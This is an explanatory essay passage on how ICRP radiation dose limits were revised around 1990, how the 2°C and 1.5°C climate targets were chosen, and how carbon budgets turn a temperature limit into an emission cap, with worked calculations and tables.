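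The United Nations committee on radiation effects had estimated a lifetime risk of 2.5% per gray in 1977, using the additive model. In 1988 the same model gave 4–5%, and the multiplicative model gave 7–11%. The revised dose estimates and additional deaths therefore raised the estimate by somewhat less than a factor of two, and the change of model roughly doubled it again. Another American committee had already obtained 6.2% with a multiplicative model in 1972, but the later deaths gave ICRP a reason to prefer that method.

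### From 1% to 4% per sievert

ICRP settled on a risk of 10% per sievert for people of all ages who receive a large dose at once. Its own calculations, averaged over Japan, the United States, Puerto Rico, Britain and China, had given 9.5%. It then halved the figure to 5% for doses that are small or received slowly, a choice it called "somewhat arbitrary". Animal experiments suggested dividing by anything from 2 to 10, while the survivor data did not seem to support much more than 2. Dividing by 10 would have given a risk of 1%, so the choice of divisor affected the estimate as much as the new evidence from Japan did.

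The result was 5% per sievert for the whole population. It was 4% for workers, because they don't include children, who are more sensitive. The 1977 figure, 1.25% before rounding, had applied to both groups.

The French Academy of Sciences and others criticised the reliance on Japanese data. The British patients provided an independent check, but an imperfect one because they were ill and the X-rays had reached only part of the body. They had 6.7 excess deaths per 10,000 person-year-gray, about half the survivors' rate. ICRP considered the agreement good, given how much the groups differed. If the British figure applied to everyone, the risk to workers would be about 2% per sievert, still well above the 1977 estimate.

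### Judging what is unacceptable

ICRP did not lower its limits at once. At a meeting in Como in September 1987, it acknowledged that the risk might be twice as high as previously estimated, but argued that the duty to optimise protection, rather than the limits, kept doses down. Calls for lower limits continued.

By 1990 the old comparison with safe industries had failed. At the average dose of 5 mSv, the new estimate gave

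0.005 × 0.04 = 0.0002,

or two deaths in 10,000 each year, twice the standard for a safe industry. ICRP abandoned the comparison altogether. It pointed out that industrial safety varies between countries and over time, and it saw little reason to think that society expects every industry to be equally safe.

Publication 60 replaced the comparison by classing exposures as unacceptable, tolerable or acceptable. An unacceptable exposure is one nobody should have to receive in normal work. A tolerable exposure is unwelcome but can reasonably be put up with, and it becomes acceptable once the employer has optimised protection. ICRP set the limit at the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable.

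To find that boundary, it tried out four yearly doses, each received in every year of a 47-year career.

| Yearly dose (mSv) | Career dose (Sv) | Lifetime risk of death from the radiation | Risk including non-fatal cancers and inherited harm | Average loss of life expectancy (years) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.8% | 2.5% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 3.6% | 5% | 0.5 |
| 30 | 1.4 | 5.3% | 7.5% | 0.7 |
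| 50 | 2.4 | 8.6% | 12% | 1.1 |

Multiplying the career dose by the risk per sievert gives nearly the same answers. A person who works from 18 to 65 and receives 20 mSv a year accumulates

47 × 0.02 = 0.94 Sv,

which at 4% per sievert carries a 3.8% risk of death. At 50 mSv a year the total is 2.35 Sv and the risk is 9.4%. Among 1,000 such workers, radiation would eventually kill about 38 at the lower dose and 94 at the higher. ICRP's own figures are slightly lower because it calculated the risk year by year, allowing for age and for deaths from other causes.

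ICRP judged 50 mSv a year "probably too high". It thought many people would find a risk of death above 8% excessive, especially in newer occupations, which ought to set an example. It decided that a worker's total dose over a career should not exceed about 1 Sv, or 21 mSv a year for 47 years.

Clarke writes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency history that ICRP thought a risk of death of one in 1,000 a year was about the most that workers ordinarily accept. Over 47 years that adds up to 4.7%, close to the 5% total for harm at 20 mSv a year. This test supports a limit near 20 mSv, but not that exact number. If only deaths are counted, 4.7% would allow about 26 mSv a year. The test would rule out even 20 mSv if it were applied to each year of life separately, because the yearly risk passes one in 1,000 when the worker is in the early sixties.

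The drafting group proposed a flat limit of 20 mSv a year, and the twelve members of the commission split six to six. The chairman, Dan Beninson, favoured the proposal but would not use a casting vote to decide it. The members compromised on 100 mSv over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year. A worker may therefore receive 50 mSv in each of two years if they receive no dose in the other three.

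ICRP reduced the limit by less than its estimate of the risk had risen. By the 1977 estimate, a worker who received the full 50 mSv ran a risk of 5 in 10,000 for that year's exposure. By the 1990 estimate, a worker who received 20 mSv ran a risk of

0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008,

or 8 in 10,000. Holding the risk at 5 in 10,000 would have required a limit of 12.5 mSv. In one respect the new test was stricter, because ICRP now judged the limit by a worker who received it every year, not by the average dose.

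### One millisievert for the public

ICRP found it much harder to say what risk the public would consider unacceptable. It calculated the effects of 1 to 5 mSv a year and concluded that they gave "no easy basis for a judgement" but suggested a limit not much above 1 mSv. It then considered natural radiation, which gives people about 1 mSv a year, excluding radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. The dose is at least twice that in some high-altitude or mineral-rich places, and few people consider them unacceptably dangerous. ICRP set the public limit at 1 mSv a year but allowed a higher dose in special circumstances if the five-year average stays within 1 mSv.

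At this limit the lifetime risk of fatal cancer is about 0.4%. ICRP's earlier standard for the public, a yearly risk of at most one in 100,000, would have given a much lower number once the risk estimate rose:

0.00001 / 0.05 = 0.0002 Sv, or 0.2 mSv.

The comparison with natural radiation led to a limit five times higher. People already receive doses of this size from natural sources, which is a reason to tolerate them but not evidence that they are harmless.

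ICRP assumed a threshold for damage to the eye and skin, and there it used a method closer to toxicology. It divided the workers' limits by ten, which gave public limits of 15 mSv a year for the lens of the eye and 50 mSv for the skin. Clarke recalls much debate over why the public needed a lower limit if the threshold was the same for everyone. ICRP answered that children might be at least twice as sensitive, and that the public is exposed for about twice as long as workers. Those two factors multiply to about four, and ICRP called the factor of ten arbitrary.

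### The American rule of 1991

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a new rule in May 1991, six months after ICRP adopted Publication 60, but kept the limit for workers at 50 mSv a year. In a 2026 proposal to revise the rule, the NRC explains that it had followed ICRP's 1977 recommendations with some exceptions, and had chosen a limit at which the risk of death roughly matched that in other industries. ICRP had stopped using that comparison shortly before the NRC issued the 1991 rule.

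Timing was the main reason the United States did not follow Publication 60. According to the foreword to Clarke's history, the country had just finished a long revision of its regulations and did not think it appropriate to start again. American specialists knew the estimates were changing. *Risk estimates for radiation-induced cancer and radiation protection standards* (1989), a conference paper from the country's advisory council on radiation, had said the 1% figure would have to rise. In 2009 American officials were still asking other countries what it had cost them to adopt the 1990 recommendations.

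By the 1990 estimate, a year's exposure at the full American limit gave a worker a risk of 20 in 10,000, twenty times the old standard for a safe industry. Few workers received doses near the limit. But the NRC left the limit unchanged, and a regulator that justifies a limit by a calculated risk ought to repeat the calculation when the risk estimate quadruples.

### What made revision possible

ICRP could revise its estimate without any new exposures because researchers were still following the ageing bomb survivors, and each year of deaths added evidence. Researchers had also recorded what shielded each survivor from the bomb, so four decades later they could recalculate the doses and compare them with the same deaths.

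ICRP kept the sievert as the unit of dose but changed some of the weights used to calculate a whole-body dose. For example, it cut the weight for the breast from 0.15 to 0.05. It still let regulators add doses calculated the new way to those already on record, so they could apply the five-year average for the public to past years.

ICRP was also a permanent body that reviewed new data every year. It wanted to keep its recommendations stable because it thought frequent changes would cause confusion. It also waited for the UN and American committees to reassess the evidence before it acted. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2013), in *International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP)*, ICRP's next full recommendations, in 2007, kept the same limits for workers and the public. ICRP could only recommend limits, however. The European Union issued a new directive in 1996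 and Britain issued new regulations in 1999, while the United States kept its old limit.

Lower limits were also easier to accept because most employers already kept doses well below 50 mSv. ICRP allowed regulators to keep a higher limit temporarily for plants that could not adapt quickly.

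## 1975–2015: How the 2°C and 1.5°C climate targets were chosen

Radiation committees could study people who had received large doses, but nobody had lived through several degrees of global warming. Some of the first people to propose a limit on warming therefore looked at how warm the Earth had been in the distant past. By 2010 almost every government had accepted a limit of 2°C. The Paris Agreement of 2015 added 1.5°C as a goal, three years before climate scientists published a full comparison of the two levels.

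### Nordhaus and the range of past climates

The American economist William Nordhaus wanted to find the cheapest way to limit carbon dioxide (CO2) in the atmosphere. His energy model needed a target, and he knew of nobody who had suggested one. In *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (1975), he proposed "as a first approximation" that the climate should stay well within its normal long-term range. He put the range between distinct climates at about 5°C and thought the present was near the warm end. Warming of more than 2 or 3°C above 1970s temperatures would therefore take the climate beyond anything observed for several hundred thousand years.

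He set the limit as a CO2 concentration rather than a temperature. Studies at the time suggested that doubling the concentration would warm the surface by 0.6 to 2.4°C, so he took a doubling as a reasonable maximum. He also ran the model with increases of 50% and 200% to see how much the choice mattered. He expected that people could remove CO2 from the air if a doubling turned out to be too much.

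Nordhaus called this way of setting a standard "deeply unsatisfactory" and its results "rough guesses". He was not even certain he was right about whether CO2 levels should rise or fall.

In the model, the carbon dioxide concentration doubled around 2030 if nobody intervened, and cutting emissions was not worth the cost until the 25-year period centred on 2020. Nordhaus concluded that there was "a comfortable amount of time" for research. This result depended partly on his discount rate, the rate at which future costs were given less weight. At 10% a year, a dollar spent in 2020 counted for little more than a cent in 1975, which favoured delaying spending for as long as possible.

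Oppenheimer and Petsonk recount in *Article 2 of the UNFCCC* that by 1979 Nordhaus had narrowed the limit to 2°C, then thought to be about the highest temperature sustained since the last ice age, and had repeated his reservations. He did not regard the past temperature range as a substitute for weighing costs against benefits, and he complained in *Thinking About Carbon Dioxide* that nobody had yet attempted that for CO2. Jaeger and Jaeger (2010), in *Three views of two degrees*, trace the 2°C limit to a "marginal remark" in his early work.

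### One degree or two

In the late 1980s, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, set up by three international bodies including the UN Environment Programme, used ecology to propose limits on warming. According to Oppenheimer and Petsonk, it first proposed limiting the rate of warming to 0.1°C per decade, based on how fast forests and coastlines could adjust. After looking at other effects, including those on coral reefs, its experts added a limit on total warming of 1 or 2°C.

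Rijsberman and Swart edited the group's report, *Targets and indicators of climatic change* (1990), for the Stockholm Environment Institute. The contributors had agreed on their targets at a workshop in Rotterdam that April. They warned that warming beyond 1°C might bring "rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear responses" and extensive damage to ecosystems (quoted in Carbon Brief, *Two degrees*, 2014). They described 2°C as an upper limit beyond which they expected the risk of grave damage to rise rapidly.

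The report therefore offered governments a cautious level and a more dangerous one. Governments later adopted the more dangerous level, and the institute now describes the report as the key source of the 2°C target. The report's contributors had also advised treating scientific uncertainty as a reason to review the targets periodically rather than to wait.

The Dutch government took the group's work seriously and pressed for limits on greenhouse gas concentrations. At a 1989 conference in Noordwijk, ministers asked the new Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, how to keep climate change "within tolerable limits". Some negotiators insisted on adding that economies should not suffer.

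Much of this wording went into the UN climate convention of 1992. Its Article 2 commits governments to stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", and to doing so soon enough that ecosystems can adapt naturally, food production is not threatened and economies can develop sustainably. The convention did not specify what level of greenhouse gases would be dangerous.

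### The German council's arithmetic

The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU, from its German initials) proposed an answer in February 1995, a month before the first conference of the convention's members opened in Berlin, for which it was writing. Most earlier studies had forecast emissions and then calculated the warming. WBGU's *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995) started from the damage that people and nature could tolerate and worked back to the emissions that would keep damage within that limit.

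The council started from two principles, the preservation of Creation and the avoidance of unreasonable costs. It interpreted the first as keeping the global average temperature within the range that had shaped present-day ecosystems. The coldest point in that range was 10.4°C, during the last ice age. The warmest was 16.1°C, in the Eemian, the warm period about 125,000 years ago. The council widened the range by half a degree at each end, which gave a maximum of

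16.1 + 0.5 = 16.6°C.

It took the average temperature in 1995 to be 15.3°C, leaving room for

16.6 − 15.3 = 1.3°C

of further warming. The world was then thought to have warmed by about 0.7°C since pre-industrial times, so the limit above the pre-industrial level was

0.7 + 1.3 = 2.0°C.

The council added the half degree to the highest temperature in the record because it wanted the tolerable range to be as generous as possible. A toxicologist's safety margin works in the opposite direction, lowering the limit as a precaution. The council's method would have given a limit of 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels with no allowance, and 1°C if it had subtracted half a degree.

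The second principle led to a limit on the speed of warming. Economists told the council that climate damage and adaptation costing 3–5% of the world's yearly output would seriously disrupt society, and the council took 5% as the most that society could bear. For comparison, western Germany was then transferring about 5% of the national product to the east each year. Most studies put the cost of doubled CO2 at 1–2%, but they left out droughts, floods and storms. The council therefore judged that warming of 0.2°C per decade, roughly the rate a doubling implied, could cost the full 5%.

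It also assumed that adapting would become harder as the temperature approached the maximum. Within the last degree below 16.6°C, the fastest tolerable warming was

0.2 × √(16.6 − T) °C per decade,

where T is the global average temperature. At 16.35°C this comes to 0.2 × √0.25, or 0.1°C per decade, and at 16.6°C it reaches zero. The council described its cost assumptions as an "educated guess" and the whole calculation as a thought experiment. It acknowledged that ecosystems might struggle with anything faster than 0.1°C per decade, the rate that the advisory group had proposed in 1988.

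A temperature that the Earth has experienced before may not be safe for people now. The IPCC estimates that sea level was 5 to 10 metres higher in the Eemian than it is today, and a rise of that size would flood many of the world's largest cities. ICRP similarly compared its limit for the public with natural radiation, but people were already living with that radiation, whereas no modern economy has existed in an Eemian climate.

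The past temperatures were uncertain. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. traces the council's figures to what he calls an obscure 1987 analysis. In *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, he repeats the calculation with the IPCC's 2021 estimate that the last warm period was 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. He adds the council's half degree to the lower figure and concludes that the target should have been 1°C. But the middle of the IPCC's range would give 1.5°C and the upper end would give 2°C, so the council's 2°C target is the highest that its own method allows with the newer estimate.

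Pielke also quotes a 1999 paper in which the method's creators called all its numerical results provisional and said they did not intend their value judgements to be accepted "now and forever world-wide".

### Two degrees and 550 parts per million

In June 1996 the environment ministers of the European Union (EU) declared that the global average temperature should not rise more than 2°C above the pre-industrial level. According to Carbon Brief, they were the first political body to endorse the limit formally. The ministers included Angela Merkel of Germany and John Gummer of Britain. Gummer reported the EU's new climate position to the British parliament alongside agreements on biocides and off-road vehicle exhaust (Hansard, 1996).

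Alongside the temperature limit, the ministers said that CO2 concentrations below 550 parts per million (ppm) should guide efforts to reduce emissions. That was close to Nordhaus's doubling of the pre-industrial level, which was about 280 ppm.

The two numbers did not fit together well. Each doubling of CO2 eventually warms the Earth by roughly the same amount, called the climate sensitivity, S. The eventual warming at a concentration C is therefore

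warming = S × log₂(C / 280).

The IPCC's best estimate of S in 1996 was 2.5°C. For 550 ppm the logarithm is 0.97, so the warming would be 2.4°C. With the IPCC's current estimate of 3°C, the warming would be 2.9°C, and staying within 2°C would require a concentration of about 440 ppm. These figures leave out methane and other greenhouse gases, which add to the warming.

The ministers had written "lower than 550", so their statement was not strictly contradictory. But a government that treated 550 ppm as the permitted level would probably have overshot 2°C. At the time, the IPCC thought that S could lie anywhere between 1.5 and 4.5°C, so 550 ppm might bring 1.5°C of warming or more than 4°C. When the target is a temperature limit, the uncertainty is instead about which rules would achieve it. Scientists later found a more direct way to convert degrees into emissions, through carbon budgets.

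### From a European position to a global one

For more than ten years 2°C remained mainly a European target. The heads of government of all 25 EU members repeated it in 2005. Developing countries resisted discussing what Article 2 meant because they feared any definition of danger would lead to caps on their own emissions. The United States called such discussions premature. At a 2008 summit of the G8 group of large economies, American diplomats reportedly removed 2°C from a text that Merkel had proposed.

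Negotiators met in Copenhagen in December 2009 but failed to agree a new climate treaty. A smaller group of leaders instead wrote a short political accord, in which they recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C.

According to Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011), in *2°C*, no scientific body had recommended the 2°C limit. They found that the figure had passed back and forth between researchers and officials until it seemed self-evident, and that neither group claimed it. The IPCC cited 2°C as the EU's proposal. The 1990 Stockholm report complicates this account because its contributors did recommend limits, though one was lower than 2°C. In its own assessment, the IPCC (2007) had written that science could only partly support a definition of dangerous climate change, because any definition involves value judgements.

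Cointe and colleagues think the 2°C target succeeded partly because it was vaguer and less binding than the other targets negotiators had discussed. These included a stabilisation level for greenhouse gases and other targets that negotiators saw as linked to it. The 2°C target was also easier to understand than any of these. At Cancún in 2010, governments formally agreed to hold warming below 2°C.

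### How 1.5°C entered the Paris Agreement

The Alliance of Small Island States, which represents about 40 island and low-lying coastal countries, considered 2°C too high. In 2009 it called for warming well below 1.5°C and for greenhouse gas concentrations equivalent to less than 350 ppm of CO2. CO2 alone had already reached about 387 ppm. The members based their case on the danger that rising seas and dying reefs would leave some of them without their territory.

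The islands did not get their 1.5°C limit at Copenhagen or Cancún, but governments promised to review the 2°C goal by 2015 and consider the lower limit. For this review, more than 70 experts answered negotiators' questions in meetings between 2013 and 2015.

The final report of the expert meetings rejected the idea that warming of up to 2°C was safe, since about 0.85°C had already caused significant harm. The experts therefore disagreed with the common description of 2°C as a "guard rail", which implies that warming below it is safe. The German council used this term, and its *Climate Protection as a World Citizen Movement* (WBGU, 2014) stated that unacceptable effects were likely to escalate beyond 2°C. The experts' report instead recommended treating 2°C as a line of defence and keeping warming as far below it as possible. The experts considered the evidence about 1.5°C less robust, but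 thought that governments might still aim for it as a precaution.

Others had questioned the idea of a safe zone earlier. *Limits to warming*, an evaluation by the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL for the debate over a temperature target, reports that effects on ecosystems grow as the world warms and that "there seems to be no threshold effect". *Setting a long-term climate objective*, from the British think tank IPPR, supports 2°C only as a peak from which temperatures should fall as fast as possible, partly to improve the odds of preserving the Greenland ice sheet.

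In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, governments agreed to hold warming to "well below 2°C" and, less firmly, to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, the figure the island states had wanted. The combination resembles ICRP's pairing of a dose limit with ALARA. But ICRP gave employers a method for deciding how far below the limit to go, whereas the Paris Agreement lets each government decide how much to contribute.

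### What another half degree would do

Governments agreed on the 1.5°C figure before they had a full assessment of it. When they adopted the Paris Agreement, they also invited the IPCC to report on that level of warming. The report appeared in October 2018 and compared the projected effects of 1.5°C and 2°C.

| Projected effect | At 1.5°C | At 2°C |
|---|---:|---:|
| Warm-water coral reefs lost | 70–90% | over 99% |
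| Arctic summers without sea ice | about one per century | at least one per decade |
| Insect species losing over half their range | 6% | 18% |
| Plant species losing over half their range | 8% | 16% |
| Vertebrate species losing over half their range | 4% | 8% |

The IPCC also expected the sea to be about 10 cm higher in 2100 with 2°C of warming than with 1.5°C, which would expose up to 10 million more people to the resulting risks. Scientists writing for the World Economic Forum (2019) credit the IPCC's report with making clear how much worse the consequences of 2°C would be.

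Warming is a third greater in the second column than in the first, but the projected range losses double or triple. Damage therefore rises more than proportionally with warming, much like the ICRP's radiation curve, which includes a squared term. The comparison supports a lower limit but doesn't show that 1.5°C is safe. That much warming is plainly unsafe for coral, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Half a Degree of Warming Could be the Difference* stressed.

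Some parts of the climate system may have real thresholds, called tipping points, beyond which a change continues largely by itself. The UK government's *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways* gives best estimates of 1.5°C for warm-water corals and for northern permafrost, 1.6°C for sea ice in the Barents Sea, 1.8°C for ocean circulation south of Greenland and 2°C for mountain glaciers. All have wide ranges of uncertainty. If these estimates are roughly right, several thresholds lie within the range governments were debating. A limit of 2°C would not avoid most of them, and even 1.5°C might not avoid the first two.

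### What cost-benefit models recommend

Nordhaus eventually did the calculation that he had found missing in the 1970s. His model, DICE, adds the cost of climate damage to the cost of cutting emissions and is used to find the emissions path with the lowest total. In October 2018, he was named joint winner of the Nobel prize in economics on the same day that the IPCC published its report on 1.5°C. In the version of DICE he was using then, the lowest-cost policy led to about 3.5°C of warming by 2100.

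A much simpler calculation shows where such a number comes from. Suppose that the world would warm by 4°C without any climate policy. Let the damage from warming of T degrees cost aT², and let holding warming down to T cost b(4 − T)², where a and b are constants. The total is smallest when one more small reduction in warming costs as much as the damage it avoids, or

aT = b(4 − T), which gives T = 4b / (a + b).

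If b is three times a, the best level of warming is 3°C. If new research triples the estimate of damage, a and b are equal and the best level falls to 2°C.

The discount rate matters as much as the damage estimate, because most of the damage lies far in the future. At 5% a year, preventing $1 trillion of damage a century from now is worth only $7.6 billion today. At 1.4%, the rate in the British government's Stern Review of 2006, it is worth about $249 billion. The review called for strong and early emissions cuts, while Nordhaus favoured a slow start. The IPCC's 2007 assessment notes the argument that this disagreement came from the review's treatment of fairness between generations.

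The economist Richard Tol examined the EU's case for 2°C in 2007 and found its arguments thin and its choice of studies selective. He pointed out that the cost-benefit analyses published by then all favoured a less strict target. The criticism was fair, because the EU had adopted a limit with potentially enormous costs without showing that the benefits were larger.

In some later models, the optimal level of warming was closer to the EU's 2°C limit. In 2020, Martin Hänsel and colleagues updated the climate science and damage estimates in DICE and used discount rates that experts had recommended in a survey. For most of those rates, the optimal path kept warming to about 2°C or less. The same year, Nicole Glanemann and colleagues used DICE with a damage estimate based on how temperature has affected countries' economic growth, and also found an optimum of about 2°C.

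These results do not prove that the ministers of 1996 were right, because an economist who prefers the older damage estimates or a higher discount rate can still defend 3°C. Each assumption is visible in the models, whereas the German council's appeal to past climates showed its assumptions only in part. But a government still has to choose the assumptions, and deciding how much weight to give future generations is as much a value judgement as setting a temperature limit.

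### A number that many states can share

Jaeger and Jaeger distinguish three interpretations of the 2°C target. It might separate safety from catastrophe, or it might strike the best balance between costs and benefits. They prefer the third, that 2°C is a focal point, an obvious answer people can settle on when they need to agree. Two friends who have to meet in a strange city but haven't arranged a place may both go to the main railway station, even if another place might be more convenient, because each thinks the other will probably go there.

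Governments face a similar problem, since one country's emission cuts achieve little unless others cut too. On this view, 2°C had to be simple, roughly sensible and already familiar, but it did not have to be the right number, and governments could change it as they gained experience. Thomas Stocker, then a co-chair of the IPCC, told Carbon Brief that the target was powerful because it was pragmatic and easy to communicate. AirClim (2025), a campaign organisation, says the limit and the emission targets derived from it influenced policy in the EU, Japan, Mexico, South Africa and several other countries.

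Pielke regards this same stability as a fault, arguing that 2°C keeps climate policy fixed even though the reasoning behind it has changed. He would replace it with the goal of ending fossil fuel use for energy, which governments can measure and control more directly. His account of the number's origin is largely right. The council could have chosen a different warm period or left out its half degree, and ministers could have adopted the 1°C in the Stockholm report. But governments did review the target, and they tightened it when the experts told them 2°C was not safe.

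The climate scientist Reto Knutti and colleagues took a position between the two in 2016. They thought global temperature was the best quantity to limit, because scientists have measured it well for more than a century and understand how human activity changes it. A temperature limit still misses some harms, such as ocean acidification. They also wrote that no scientific assessment had justified 2°C as a safe level, and that science alone could not do so. Their main complaint was that the target had not brought about the necessary emissions cuts, although it had helped to organise the debate. Since the steps needed at the time were nearly the same for 1.5°C and 2°C, they thought agreeing on how to start cutting emissions was more urgent than agreeing on the final limit.

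Richard Betts of Britain's Met Office has compared 2°C to a speed limit. The danger at a given speed depends on the road, the weather and the driver, but a separate limit for every situation would be unworkable, so officials use judgement to choose one simple number. The comparison is a good answer to the charge that 2°C is arbitrary, but it is less helpful on enforcement. Each driver has a speedometer and can slow down alone, whereas no country controls the Earth's temperature, and a 2°C limit does not specify how much CO2 each country may emit.

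## From 2009: Carbon budgets, which turn a temperature target into an emission cap

The 2°C target also left open how much CO2 the world could emit. In 2009 three groups of climate scientists published much the same finding, that warming is nearly proportional to the total CO2 people have ever emitted. Any temperature limit therefore implies a maximum total. The carbon budget is the part of that total that people can still emit while keeping a stated chance of staying below the limit.

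### The trillionth tonne

Allen, Frame, Huntingford and colleagues (2009), in *Warming caused by cumulative carbon emissions towards the trillionth tonne*, ran simple climate models through a wide range of emission paths. Paths with the same total emissions led to nearly the same peak temperature, whether emissions peaked early or late. Emitting a trillion tonnes of carbon, or 3.67 trillion tonnes of CO2, most likely caused 2°C of warming, with a 5–95% range of 1.3 to 3.9°C. People had already emitted about half that amount of carbon by then.

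In the same issue of *Nature*, Malte Meinshausen and colleagues estimated that emitting 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2000 and 2050 would give a 25% chance of passing the 2°C target, and emitting 1,440 billion tonnes would give a 50% chance. Burning all the proven reserves of coal, oil and gas would release more than 2,000 billion tonnes of CO2. In June Damon Matthews and colleagues reported that each trillion tonnes of carbon warms the Earth by 1.0 to 2.1°C.

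These results changed what climate policy had to achieve. If total CO2 emissions determine the warming, emitting more slowly only delays when the world reaches a given temperature. *Save 'trillionth tonne' warn Oxford scientists* (2009) reported the researchers' conclusion that emissions had to stop altogether before the total reached the limit.

### Why the line is nearly straight

Warming is roughly proportional to cumulative emissions because two opposite effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne of CO2 in the air traps a little less heat than the one before. Warming follows the logarithm of the concentration, so going from 380 to 480 ppm has only about three-quarters of the effect of going from 280 to 380. But as emissions accumulate, the oceans and land absorb a smaller share of each new tonne, and the deep ocean draws less heat away from the surface.

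The timing of emissions hardly matters, for a similar reason. If everyone stopped emitting tomorrow, the oceans would keep absorbing CO2, which would cool the surface. They would also keep warming in response to the heat already trapped, which would keep the surface temperature up. Over several decades these effects roughly offset each other, so a tonne of CO2 emitted in 1950 contributes about as much to today's temperature as a tonne emitted in 2010. The match is partly a coincidence, and warming may not stay proportional to total emissions when the total is very large.

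The slope of the line is the transient climate response to cumulative emissions, or TCRE. In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. People emitted about 2,770 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2025, which at the best estimate gives

2.77 × 0.45 = 1.25°C.

Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, an annual update of IPCC figures, put total human-caused warming in 2025 at 1.37°C. Methane and other gases account for the part not caused by CO2, after subtracting the cooling from particles in polluted air. This is only a partial check on the slope, because scientists use past warming to estimate it.

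As in the linear no-threshold model, the straight line means that everyone's contributions can be added up. But climate scientists only have to extend their line from about 1.4°C of warming to 1.5 or 2°C, while radiation committees had to extend theirs from the large doses bomb survivors received to doses many times smaller.

### The formula for what remains

The IPCC calculates the remaining budget as

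B = (L − W − G − Z) / TCRE − F.

L is the temperature limit and W is the human-caused warming so far. G is the further warming expected from gases and particles other than CO2. Z is any warming that would occur after CO2 emissions stopped. F allows for feedbacks that the other terms leave out, such as CO2 released by thawing permafrost.

For 1.5°C, Forster and colleagues took W as the average for 2016–2025, which was 1.24°C. They estimated G at 0.10°C and Z at zero. The temperature still available was therefore

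1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 − 0 = 0.16°C,

and the CO2 that would cause it was

0.16 / 0.45 × 1,000 = 356 billion tonnes.

That amount counts from the middle of the decade, because W is a ten-year average. People emitted 213 billion tonnes between then and the end of 2025, and the feedbacks account for another 7 billion. Subtracting both leaves 136 billion tonnes. The published figure is 130 billion, because the real calculation used unrounded numbers.

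This budget gives only an even chance of success, since the true TCRE is as likely to be above 0.45 as below it. For better odds, the calculation has to allow for a higher TCRE. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is a 67% chance that the true value is below about 0.53, and the budget becomes

0.16 / 0.53 × 1,000 − 220 = 82 billion tonnes.

For an 83% chance of meeting the target, the same calculation uses a TCRE of 0.63, the top of the IPCC's likely range, and gives 34 billion tonnes. Both results are close to the published figures.

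| Chance of staying below the limit | Budget for 1.5°C (billion tonnes of CO2 from January 2026) | Budget for 1.7°C | Budget for 2°C |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 130 | 500 | 1,050 |
| 67% | 80 | 390 | 860 |
| 83% | 30 | 300 | 690 |

Raising the odds of meeting the target from 50% to 83% cuts the 2°C budget by a third and the 1.5°C budget by three-quarters. The same 220 billion tonnes are subtracted from every budget, which removes most of a small budget but little of a large one. At the 2025 rate of about 42 billion tonnes a year, the three budgets for 1.5°C would last roughly three years, two years, and nine months, respectively.

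A carbon budget with an 83% chance of keeping warming within 1.5°C still has about a one in six chance of failing. The FDA chose a cancer risk of one in a million for residues in meat, though the two risks are not directly comparable, because passing 1.5°C is not itself a death or an illness. Nobody could set a carbon budget with a one in a million chance of failure, because the uncertainty in TCRE (the warming per tonne of CO2 emitted) is too wide on its own.

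The percentages in the table also leave out the other uncertainties. The estimate of G assumes that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane emissions by about half, nitrous oxide by a fifth and sulphur dioxide by four-fifths. Depending on how those cuts go, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, which is more than the whole amount left for 1.5°C. If Z were 0.1°C instead of zero, the even-odds budget would be

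0.06 / 0.45 × 1,000 − 220 = −87 billion tonnes.

A negative budget means past emissions have already committed the world to more than 1.5°C of warming. According to Forster and colleagues, budgets for a high chance of staying within a low temperature limit turn negative once these uncertainties are included.

### Emissions and changes of method

The IPCC's 2021 report gave a budget of 500 billion tonnes of CO2, counted from the start of 2020, for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Six years later the budget had shrunk by about 370 billion tonnes. People had emitted roughly 250 billion tonnes, which accounts for two-thirds of the reduction. Another 100 billion or so came from better models of polluting particles. These particles reflect sunlight, so cleaning up the air exposes warming they had masked, and this effect is larger in the newer models. A change of emission scenarios and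 a slightly higher estimate of past warming explain the rest.

| Estimate for 1.5°C at even odds | Counted from January | Billion tonnes of CO2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| IPCC, 2021 | 2020 | 500 |
| Indicators of Global Climate Change, 2025 edition | 2025 | 130 |
| Indicators of Global Climate Change, 2026 edition | 2026 | 130 |
| Global Carbon Budget, 2025 edition | 2026 | 170 |
| Global Carbon Budget, 2026 edition | 2027 (probably) | 150 |

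The Indicators estimate did not change between its last two editions, although the world emitted about 42 billion tonnes in the year between them. This is probably partly because a new version of a temperature record slightly lowered the estimate of past warming. At the best estimate of TCRE, a revision of 0.01°C changes the budget by 22 billion tonnes, or about half a year's emissions.

The Global Carbon Budget comes from the Global Carbon Project, an international research group. For the 2025 edition, the group averaged the IPCC's budget less emissions since 2020 (250 billion tonnes) and the Indicators estimate less emissions in 2025 (90 billion tonnes), which gave 170 billion tonnes. The group's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* gives the new figure of 150 billion tonnes. Repeating the averaging with the latest Indicators estimate, and subtracting a further year's emissions, gives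 147 billion tonnes, so the method has probably stayed the same.

Estimates of past emissions also change. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the new edition raised its estimates of historical fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, mostly because cement reabsorbs less CO2 than scientists had thought.

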